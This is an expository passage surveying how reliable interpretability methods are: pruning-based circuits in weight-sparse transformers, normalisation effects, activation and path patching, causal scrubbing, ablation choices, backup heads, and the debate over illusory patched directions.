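- **Two names.** Continue "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him", the pronoun for the first name.
- **Questions.** End a sentence with a question mark or a full stop.

Drori mostly reproduced the main result. On the first two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss, even though Drori measured circuit size in nodes rather than edges. On the third task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked readable. In one circuit for the two-names task, a head attends mostly to the start of the sentence, where its value channels respond to male or female names. This raises or lowers the logit of "him".

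Drori then changed the pronoun task into nonsense. The correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, so "when leo went to the woods," should continue with "is". A model trained on stories would not learn this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required word a probability above 95%. The real task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so circuit size is somewhat informative. But 30 nodes is still small, and a researcher who saw only the circuit's size and loss would have taken it for a discovery. The theorem on pruning random transformers gives a reason to expect circuits like this.

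### Circuits that differ inside

The nonsense circuit performs a task that the model does not perform. On real tasks, Drori found circuits that give the same answers as the model but compute them differently.

One pronoun circuit uses only one attention head. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit contains none of the head's query or key channels, so every score is equal and the head attends evenly to all the tokens. The circuit still works because the head's remaining value channels respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so an even average contains little except the name. Wen and colleagues proved that uniform attention can be enough for bracket languages, and here pruning a model that had learned to attend selectively produced a circuit for which it is also enough.

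Freezing every key channel at one average value instead of zero also makes the keys the same at all positions, so in a model without position-dependent keys, softmax still spreads the attention evenly.

Pruning changed the roles of other nodes. In the two-names task, one early node is negative on female names in the circuit but positive on male names in the full model. In the circuit, another node's value at the last token depends on the gender of the first name and lowers the logit of "him" when that name is female. In the full model, its value there doesn't depend on the first name. A third node separates questions from statements only after pruning. Pruning doesn't change the weights into these nodes, but it removes some of the signals that arrive through them, so the remaining input can represent something else.

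Gao and colleagues' removal test might not reveal the missing attention pattern. The value channels in the pronoun circuit probably carry the name in the full model too, so ablating them would also impair that model. The circuit would then appear both sufficient and necessary, even though it omits how the model finds the name.

### Same answers on one set of prompts

Drori's last test used new inputs. The prompts used for pruning on the two-names task always named two people of opposite genders, so two different rules gave the right answer every time.

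| Prompt | Correct | Pronoun for the first name | Opposite of the second name's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| when leo went to the shop, mia urged | him | him | him |
| when leo went to the shop, alex urged | him | him | her |

(Alex counts as a male name in this data.) Only prompts like the one in the second row can distinguish between the rules. On those, the full model with 3,072 channels gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, compared with 89% when the genders differed. It must therefore rely mainly on the first name, although the gap means the second may also have some influence.

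Drori pruned this model 100 times, changing only the random start and the order of the data, and kept the 77 circuits that reached the target loss. On same-gender prompts, many of them gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero, as a circuit that follows the wrong rule would, while others got it right. Runs that differ only by chance can therefore produce circuits that reach the same target loss on the original prompts but behave in opposite ways on slightly different ones. The test inputs are simple enough that anyone who prunes on a narrow set of prompts could run a similar test.

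### How normalisation favours small circuits

One cause of these results is layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model computes its logits. Suppose that in the full model, many nodes together write 10 units in the direction that raises the correct logit, while everything else in the residual stream has length 30 at right angles to it. After division by the total length, the correct direction has a share of

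$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{10^2+30^2}}\approx 0.32 .$$

A small circuit keeps a tenth of the useful writing, 1 unit, and deletes nearly everything else, leaving length 1. Its share is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2+1^2}}\approx 0.71 .$$

The circuit writes a tenth as much as the full model but has more than twice the effect. With the full model's divisor, its share would be only 0.03. Gao and colleagues argue that unnatural states should mostly hurt a circuit, but their argument doesn't account for this kind of gain. The scale they fit to the logits after pruning can also compensate for a weak output.

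Drori measured the residual stream before the final normalisation and found it smaller in pruned models. Freezing the normalisation divisors at their full-model values led to much larger circuits at the same loss, but not reliably better ones. On same-gender prompts, circuits from the 3,072-channel model improved, while those from the 1,024-channel model got worse. Drori notes that luck in the search settings may explain the difference, because each model's 100 runs shared one set of tuned settings.

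Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, applied a similar correction to vision transformers and tested whether sparse weights lead to simpler circuits. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from trained image classifiers and retrained them to recover accuracy. For each of 100 classes, such as "American alligator", Zhang then found a small set of nodes that reproduced the model's decisions about that class. During this search, every normalisation had to divide by at least the value it used in the full model, which prevents the amplification. Zhang also trimmed the circuits so that all matched their own models equally well. Without the limit on normalisation, circuits from the dense model lost more of their accuracy than circuits from the sparsest models, so the sparsest models would have looked simpler than they were.

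With both corrections, the sparse models' circuits were no smaller. Dense models' circuits contained 15.0% of the nodes on average, and circuits from the main set of pruned models contained 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more. The pruned circuits were about 3 and 9 times smaller when measured in weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the models. The weight matrices did become more modular, meaning they split more cleanly into groups of strongly connected neurons. A picture of the weights would have shown this modularity and suggested simpler computation. But Zhang's models were pruned after training, whereas Gao and colleagues' models had to learn with few weights, so both results can be right.

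### Pruning or training at fault

Drori blames the pruning method and says that little can be concluded from the results about whether training with sparse weights is a good idea. In most of the experiments, Drori set deleted nodes to zero, because this usually gave much smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues had originally used averages. In hindsight, Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun. A commenter on the post was surprised, because their own group had generally found that averages give smaller circuits. The two groups used different models and tasks, and nobody has explained the disagreement.

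It is therefore unclear how many of the published circuits have these faults. Drori did not examine the string-quote circuit, and the long-list experiment supports the bracket circuit independently of the pruning. But the replication shows that a circuit can be small, have low loss and suggest a readable story, yet still misdescribe the model.

Another commenter proposed pruning by ablating random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or by letting an adversary choose the subset that raises the loss most. When a method ablates all of these nodes at once, it can choose deletions whose effects cancel. Suppose that deleting node A raises the correct logit by 3 and deleting node B lowers it by 3. Both matter to the model, but deleting them together changes nothing, so the search can discard both. An adversary would delete only B, and the resulting error would show that B belongs in the circuit.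 The adversary has to use the same subset for a whole batch of prompts, because otherwise it could exploit noise to make even a faithful circuit fail. The commenter's group uses this approach to break weights into simpler components, and expects that it would make freezing the divisors unnecessary.

As a simpler check, Drori ranked a model's nodes by how much ablating each one hurts the task, then counted how many of the top 20 appear in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes had activations with no clear pattern, and Drori suspects that they only keep the network's internal values in their normal range. A circuit that omits such nodes may still describe the interesting part of the computation fairly well.

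Removal tests have also failed in another sparse model. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of GPT-2 small with about 68% of its main weights at zero. On two of four tasks, including indirect object identification, the model's performance barely fell or slightly improved when they ablated the circuits they had found. This isn't a direct test of Gao and colleagues' method, because Yan, Huang and colleagues used a far less sparse model, didn't limit its activations, and ranked its parts by gradients instead of learning masks.

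Yan and colleagues' own method avoids sparse training. They approximate each weight matrix of an existing model as a product of two sparse matrices and treat the coordinates between the two as the units of a circuit. Ablating the selected units in GPT-2 small, after some further training of the non-zero entries, impaired performance on all four tasks. The conversion used less than 1% as much text as training their sparse model.

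Limiting activations is different from limiting weights. As *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* explains, sparse activations mean that each feature is active only occasionally, while sparse weights mean that most connections do not exist. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of each layer's 8,192 neurons to be active at a time. Eleven neurons were enough to complete "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat" at 95% of the full model's probability. When those eleven were set to zero and the rest of the model was left running, the probability of "eat" fell to about a fifth of its original value. The model depends heavily on these neurons but has another, weaker way to produce the same word.

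### Testing one weight at a time

Instead of searching for a circuit, researchers can ask when a single weight matters, without first choosing a task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) did this for non-zero feed-forward weights from Gao and colleagues' model, one of Drori's sparse models, a dense counterpart, and the small dense language model Pythia-70M.

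They set one weight to zero, ran the model on a large body of text and recorded where its predictions changed. Another language model looked at the most affected places and wrote up to 100 short programs, each a guess at what these places have in common, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`". To score a guess $f$, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where $f$ holds. If $L_0$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_\varnothing$ the loss with the weight gone and $L_f$ the loss with the weight restored only where $f$ holds, the share of the effect that $f$ recovers is

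$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0}.$$

A good description recovers at least 75% of the effect, and its opposite recovers at most 25%. The description must also apply to no more than half of all positions, since one that applied everywhere would recover the whole effect. A program that picked half the positions at random would recover about 50% of the effect.

| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Ten new texts, strict test |
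|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The table shows the percentage of sampled weights that have a good description. The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31% for sparse models, but the strict test in the last column gives 9.6% and 15.0%. This test requires a weight's average score on ten separate pieces of text to pass reliably, and it gives the most trustworthy comparison between models. Changing the language model that writes the descriptions changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but not the order of the four models.

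Some of the descriptions give detail that a label for a whole neuron hides. In Gao and colleagues' model, one neuron that responds to numbers has nine non-zero input weights, whose descriptions distinguish one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, among other cases. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the score depended heavily on the kind of description allowed. The best score was −0.98 when the programs could use only the current token, because a quotation mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. The score rose to 0.83 when they could also use up to eight previous tokens.

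This experiment leaves the rest of the network running, so it measures an effect in the intact model, which a pruned circuit does not. But it answers a narrower question. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say their descriptions cover when a weight matters, not what it computes. Removing weights one at a time can also miss redundant ones, and most of the non-zero weights failed the strict test, even in the sparse models.

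### Making attention sparse after training

Training a sparse model from the beginning is so expensive that some researchers start from a finished one. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, leave the weight matrices dense and make the attention patterns sparse instead. They add a gate $g_{ij}$, either 0 or 1, to every link between two positions:

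$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i}g_{ij}\,a_{ij}\,W_{OV}x_j,\qquad P(g_{ij}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(W_Qx_i)^\top(W_Kx_j)}} .$$

A closed gate sets a link to exactly zero, which softmax alone cannot do. Further training reduces the expected number of open gates while the model's loss on ordinary text stays near a target. If the loss rises above the target, training puts less weight on closing gates.

After sparsity training, GPT-2 (124 million parameters) had 0.22% of its attention links open, and OLMo-7B (7 billion) had 0.44%. GPT-2's loss rose only slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50, as did OLMo-7B's, from 2.25 to about 2.29. GPT-2's heatmaps average far less than one open link per row, so most rows are blank. A head with no useful output can now close all its gates instead of putting its weight on an attention sink.

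To find circuits, Draye and colleagues ranked the model's parts by activation patching with an altered prompt, then added them in order until they accounted for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. On a task that requires copying a sequence of letters, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads, all with clean induction stripes, while the original needed 61. Across all the tasks, circuits in the sparse models had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. The reduction in links is partly built in, as it was for edges in weight-sparse models, because almost all the links are gone before the search begins, so the reduction in heads is better evidence of a simpler mechanism.

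A blank cell is more informative in these heatmaps than in ordinary ones, because a closed gate stops the head from carrying anything directly between those two positions on that input, whatever the length of the value vector. An open gate does not show that the prediction depends on the link. The ranking measures each part's effect in the running model, but the final circuit passes only a test of sufficiency. For each model, the researchers replaced omitted parts with either zeros or averages and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit. They warn against treating these circuits as complete explanations.

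The circuits were also found in the retrained model, not in the original GPT-2. Draye and colleagues trained it to keep its predictions close to the original's, but they describe the training as letting the model reorganise its connections. The original may copy letters with the same 9 heads, leaving the other 52 dispensable, or it may spread the work over all 61 in a way that the retraining replaced.

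## Interventions and new inputs as tests of causal structure

A circuit that works in isolation, or in a retrained copy of a model, may not be the one the original model uses. To test whether it is, researchers change a value inside the original model while the rest keeps running, and check whether the output changes as it should if the proposed mechanism is correct.

The textbook account of the induction head makes three claims about what the second-layer head receives. In A B … A, its query comes from the final A, its key at B's position comes from the previous-token head's copy of A, and its value at that position comes from B itself. Three methods can test these claims:

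| Method | What the researcher swaps | What the hypothesis predicts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | the previous-token head's output at B's position, for its output on C B … A | the final A stops attending to B's position, and B's logit falls | attention and logit stay the same |
| Path patching | the text that reaches the induction head by every route the hypothesis leaves out | the loss on each token stays the same | the loss changes on many tokens |
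| Causal scrubbing | every value that the hypothesis treats as interchangeable, for its value on another text | the average loss stays the same | the average loss rises |

### Activation patching

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains activation patching with an example about landmarks. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the output of one part. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that part's output with the stored one. If the model completes the sentence with "Paris" instead of "Rome", the part matters for recalling the location.

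For the induction head, the patch in the table replaces the copy of A with a copy of C. A more demanding test also changes the final token, so that the model reads A B … C. If the hypothesis is right, the patched model should predict B, even though C never appeared earlier. Damage to the model could easily lower B's logit, but it is unlikely to make the model predict B where the intact model would not.

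Patching can also show what a head copies. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* describes inserting a head's output into a new text. If this makes the next token of the copied word more likely, the head does some kind of copying. If it also makes the token after that more likely, the head probably copies the whole word.

One weakness is that the patched output enters the residual stream, where it can affect every later component. B's logit might fall because the induction head used the copy of A in its value instead of its key. Testing the key alone requires changing only the route into the key.

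### Path patching

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) rewrites a model so that each route from input to output has its own copy of the input. A hypothesis is a list of the routes thought to be important. Those routes receive the real text, and all others receive a different text. If the list is complete, the output should not change.

Researchers tested the induction hypothesis on a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. They had used the attention patterns to pick out one previous-token head and two induction heads. The hypothesis scores 100% if the loss on every token stays the same, and 0% if the loss is no better than when the induction heads are fed an unrelated text.

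The textbook account of induction heads scored 28.2%. Taken separately, its claims scored 48.7% for the query, 53.3% for the key and 64.1% for the value. Letting the induction heads also receive the relevant tokens through other first-layer heads raised the score, and allowing matches on up to three consecutive tokens raised it again.

To find what was still missing, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked at individual tokens where the loss had changed. In one article, the phrase "Newport Folk" appears before "Newport Jazz". At the second "Newport", the original model wrongly predicts "Folk" by induction, so the patched model, which is worse at induction, gets a lower loss there. But the patched model did worse on many names that had appeared before. The researchers concluded that one of the heads also "parrots", attending to tokens that tend to recur, whatever came before them. Adding the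 routes needed for this raised the score to 73.5%.

### Causal scrubbing

Path patching tests which routes matter but not what information they carry. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a method that also tests hypotheses about what each part represents. Suppose the hypothesis is that one part checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. The part's value on an input that starts with 5 should then be interchangeable with its value on one that starts with 8. If the part really tracks the exact number, the swap will disturb the output. The method simultaneously makes every swap the hypothesis permits and replaces anything unimportant under the hypothesis with its value on a random input.

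A companion post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, applies the method to what appears to be the same two-layer model. It covers only places in the text where the current token makes induction likely to help. The model's loss there was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received an unrelated text. The researchers then measured how much of this 0.053 increase each hypothesis recovered.

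The claim about the query recovered 51%, the one about the key 79% and the one about the value 90%. All three together recovered only 35%. The test of the key was strict because the researchers took the previous-token head's attention pattern from the unrelated text and used the real text only for the head's contribution from the preceding position.

Both groups then refined the hypothesis in similar ways:

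| What the induction heads may use | Path patching | Causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| only the textbook routes | 28.2% | 35% |
| also the relevant tokens as other first-layer heads pass them on | 48.6% | 62% |
| also up to three consecutive tokens | 55.2% | 76% |
| final version | 73.5% | 86% |

The final version for causal scrubbing adds three first-layer heads that attend to repeats of the current token, and treats them as if they attended only to the current token itself. A looser version, which left these heads and the previous-token head untouched, recovered 91%.

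The percentages in the two columns aren't directly comparable. Path patching counts every change in a token's loss, whereas causal scrubbing compares average losses, so improvements on some tokens can offset damage on others. The textbook mechanism fails as a full account of these heads under both methods, but the results don't show that it is absent, since every refined version still contains it.

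A good score does not prove a hypothesis. Redwood Research notes that the method can't distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the data. It can also overrate a hypothesis that leaves out an inhibiting part, if that part does nothing but harm on the tested inputs. Buck Shlegeris, one of the post's authors, later commented that its core contribution was negative results about interpretability. Shlegeris thought that nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size. Someone pointed out in reply that the method had supported explanations of some very small networks, including one that does modular arithmetic.

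### Zero, mean or another input

All of these tests need a replacement for the original value. Zero ablation deletes everything a part contributes, and mean ablation keeps only its average. Resampled ablation uses the part's value from another input, which keeps the usual range of values but breaks their connection to the current text.

Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling can disagree about even a simple part. Suppose a neuron is +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, and the next layer uses only its square. The square is always 1, so resampling changes nothing. Zero and mean ablation both set the neuron to 0, which makes the square 0 and may wreck the output. Redwood Research prefers resampling because researchers usually claim that a part carries no relevant information about the input, not that the model would work without it. *Optimal ablation for interpretability*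 (2024) proposes instead replacing the part's value with the constant that gives the model the lowest average loss.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 using prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 42-", which the model continues with another number 88.1% of the time. They changed the number in the prompt either by adding random noise or by substituting a different number, let the change reach the output only through chosen heads, and compared the results.

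| Change to the prompt's number | Through head A | Through head B | Through all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| random noise | 82.5% | 83.9% | 26.9% |
| a different number | 88.0% | 88.3% | 88.1% |

The table gives the probability that the model continues with a number. Both heads seem to matter when the intervention uses noise, but neither does when it uses a different number. The researchers suspect that these heads detect that the token is a number, which is true in every prompt. Whether the heads belong in the circuit depends on whether the behaviour to be explained includes choosing a number rather than some other kind of token.

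*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows the same problem in a transformer whose correct circuit is known, because a compiler built its weights from a short program. At each position, the program outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection from the input to an attention head carries only the token's position. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit. Resampling from another text leaves the information intact, because a given position is encoded the same way in every text, so the connection can be left out of the circuit.

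Earlier researchers had tested three automated search methods on this model. The methods used resampling, but the researchers compared the results with the circuit that zero ablation requires, and all three methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues had all three search over connections and compared the results with the circuit that resampling requires, each method recovered that circuit perfectly.

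### One circuit with many scores

Miller and colleagues also re-tested the best-known circuit in GPT-2, which performs indirect object identification. Its discoverers had reported that 87% of the model's preference for the right name, measured in logits, remains when everything outside the circuit takes its average value.

The score depended on how the circuit was tested. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections instead of whole heads, the score rose substantially, and when they also used the circuit's own token positions, the median was well over 100%. This result is awkward because that version of the test best matches the discoverers' hypothesis, which described the circuit in terms of connections and positions. Scores were lower when ablation used resampled values instead of averages, and when it covered every token position instead of only the circuit's own. Even the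 order of the two names in the prompt consistently affected the score.

The circuit's score also depends on how results are averaged across prompts. Suppose the full model prefers the right name by 4 logits on one prompt and by 1 on another, while the circuit prefers it by 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's total gives 5/5, or 100%, even though the circuit matches the model on neither prompt. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that scores varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent.

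They argue that a circuit is the best one only relative to a stated ablation and measure. Mahale's 2026 comparison of thousands of search procedures on the same task supports the same conclusion. Some choices are still better than others. A researcher who claims that particular connections matter should ablate connections, and a circuit that holds up under several kinds of ablation has better support than one that depends on a particular kind.

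### Backup heads

Ablation can also miss a part that the model uses, because other parts may compensate for its loss. Suppose head M adds 3 to the logit of the right answer and head N adds 0.5. When a researcher ablates M, N's contribution rises to 3. The total falls only from 3.5 to 3, so M seems to have supplied a seventh of the total when it actually supplied six sevenths. Path patching can reveal the compensation. If the researcher ablates M but holds N at its original value, the total falls to 0.5.

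GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification contains backup name mover heads, which take over when the main name mover heads are ablated. Makelov and colleagues also cite evidence that normally dormant later parts of large language models become active when an earlier part is ablated. A small effect from ablating a part is therefore weak evidence that the part is idle.

Ablating more heads at once can reveal redundancy that a smaller ablation misses. On Crosbie and Shutova's task with pairs of word categories, ablating the top 1% of induction heads lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy by 3.2 points, while ablating the top 3% lowered it by 30 points, about nine times as much. Ablating a random 3% of heads lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points. The experiment doesn't show whether the remaining heads changed their behaviour or had already been doing the same work.

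Patching single heads can fail for a similar reason. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, looked for the signal GPT-2 uses to identify which of two names came first. In the ninth layer, patching any one head never changed the model's answer as predicted, but patching the whole attention layer's output did about 48% of the time. The heads carry the signal together, and each head's share is too small to change the answer.

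Redundancy also affects tests that keep a circuit and replace the rest. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that if several identical heads decide an answer by majority vote, any majority of them gets a perfect score. The test shows that those heads are sufficient but does not find the others.

### Simplified models on new kinds of input

A simplified model can match the original on familiar inputs and fail on new ones, as Drori's pruned circuits did when both names had the same gender. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested this systematically in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on 200,000 bracket strings, with 20 bracket types and nesting up to 10 deep. The test strings had familiar arrangements of opening and closing brackets, new arrangements, or deeper nesting. The original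 models were almost perfect on new arrangements and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

The researchers simplified the second head in three ways:

- **Dimensionality reduction.** They found the directions along which the head's queries and keys varied most on 1,000 training strings, and discarded the rest.
- **Clustering.** They sorted queries and keys into groups and replaced each vector with the centre of its group.
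- **One-hot attention.** They gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position. Unlike the other two, this method doesn't depend on a sample of data.

The simplified model, which kept only four directions, made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements, but often differed on new ones, which the original still handled almost perfectly. Simplifying by clustering produced a similar gap. Someone who studied either simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

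Friedman and colleagues found a likely cause in the strongest directions, which captured coarse properties such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. Those properties are often enough to find the correct bracket in strings like those in the training data. Even with eight directions, the simplified model failed on some brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original model got right. A direction that varies little across the training data can therefore be important on other inputs.

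One-hot attention matched the original on everything except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. The original often gave its highest weight to the correct bracket but spread too much of the remaining weight over other brackets. A researcher who read only the brightest cell in each row of the heatmap would therefore overestimate how well the model handles deep nesting.

In the second task, Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java functions, then reduced the dimensions of one attention head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Agreement did not clearly drop on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because real code offers other clues about which bracket comes next.

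The largest gaps came when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the function. Simplifying one head with the pattern of an induction head cut agreement with the original model to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% in the new languages. These figures cover only cases the original got right, so the simplification had removed something the copying mechanism needs. The models were small, and fitting the simplifications to more varied data might reduce some of the gaps.

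### When a patch creates its own mechanism

A head or layer usually carries several kinds of information at once, so researchers often patch a single direction within its output. If $h$ is the current vector, $h'$ is the vector from another input and $v$ is a direction of length one, the patch is

$$h\;\longrightarrow\;h+(v^\top h'-v^\top h)\,v .$$

Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find the direction $v$ along which patching best produces the desired change in output. Makelov and colleagues argue that such a patch can succeed by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use.

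Their example is a network that copies a number $x$. Its hidden vector is $(x,0,x)$, and its output is the third coordinate plus twice the second. The table shows what happens when the input is 1 and the patch comes from an input of 5.

| Direction patched | Hidden vector after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| third coordinate | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| first coordinate | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| second coordinate | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
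| first and second in equal parts | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The first coordinate varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is zero on every input. Patching along a direction that combines the two equally takes the difference between the inputs in the first coordinate and writes half of it into the second. The output changes to 5, just as it would if the network stored its number along that direction.

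Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2's ninth feed-forward layer. Earlier work had found that this layer contributes little to indirect object identification. They trained one direction there and another in the residual stream just after it, each meant to reverse the signal for which name came first. They then removed the part of the feed-forward direction that later computation cannot read, and the part of the residual-stream direction that the main heads for the task cannot read.

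| What they patched | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| its readable part only | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

The numbers are the average fall in the model's preference for the right name, and a value above 100% means the model now tends to prefer the wrong one. In the residual stream, all three patches have similar effects. In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect disappears without the unreadable part, and patching the whole layer slightly increases the preference for the right name. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the layer's weights with random ones and still found a direction with a strong effect.

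They report the same pattern for facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They also show that when such a patch succeeds, a small edit to the layer's weights can change the fact. Being able to edit a fact in a layer is therefore poor evidence that the model stores it there.

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations normally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a good explanation may also include such directions. They apply the readable-part test to the toy network's third coordinate, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the true mechanism. Its readable part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector changes the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the test would classify this coordinate as an illusion too.

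That result depends on the vector's length. The patching formula requires a direction of length one, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. Rescaled to length one, it changes the output to 5, so the third coordinate passes. This contradicts Wu and colleagues, who say that rescaling would make the problem worse. The illusory direction also passes, because the network has a single output and every direction that affects it has the same readable part after rescaling. The toy example therefore can't show that the test separates true mechanisms from false ones. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the toy network's coordinates would swap the roles of the two directions.

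The argument about GPT-2 is harder to dismiss, because the feed-forward layer writes to 768 dimensions and the test can distinguish between directions. Wu and colleagues object that the patch changed GPT-2's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They add that a 50% fall in preference can be trivial, for example when the probability of the right name goes from 50.5% to 50.25%. But the patch does have a real effect. GPT-2 normally favours the right name by odds of about 33 to 1, and a typical fall of 46.7% would reduce those odds to roughly 6 to 1.

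Their criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction that changes one answer into another does not necessarily show anything about how the model recalls facts in general.

Both groups agree that the feed-forward layer carries little of the name signal. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got about 4% there and 70% in the residual stream. They disagree about what a partly successful patch in that layer means. Random weights also allow such a patch, so the patch alone can't be evidence that training put a mechanism there. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for a direction in the residual stream, which all information at a position must pass through, and then checking which parts of the model write to that direction and which read from it.

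Even a well-placed patch may change too little or too much. Canby, Davies and colleagues, in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared methods for altering a single property inside a model and found a trade-off between changing that property completely and leaving other properties alone. The output may therefore change because a thorough intervention disturbed something else, or stay the same because a more selective one left some of the original property intact.
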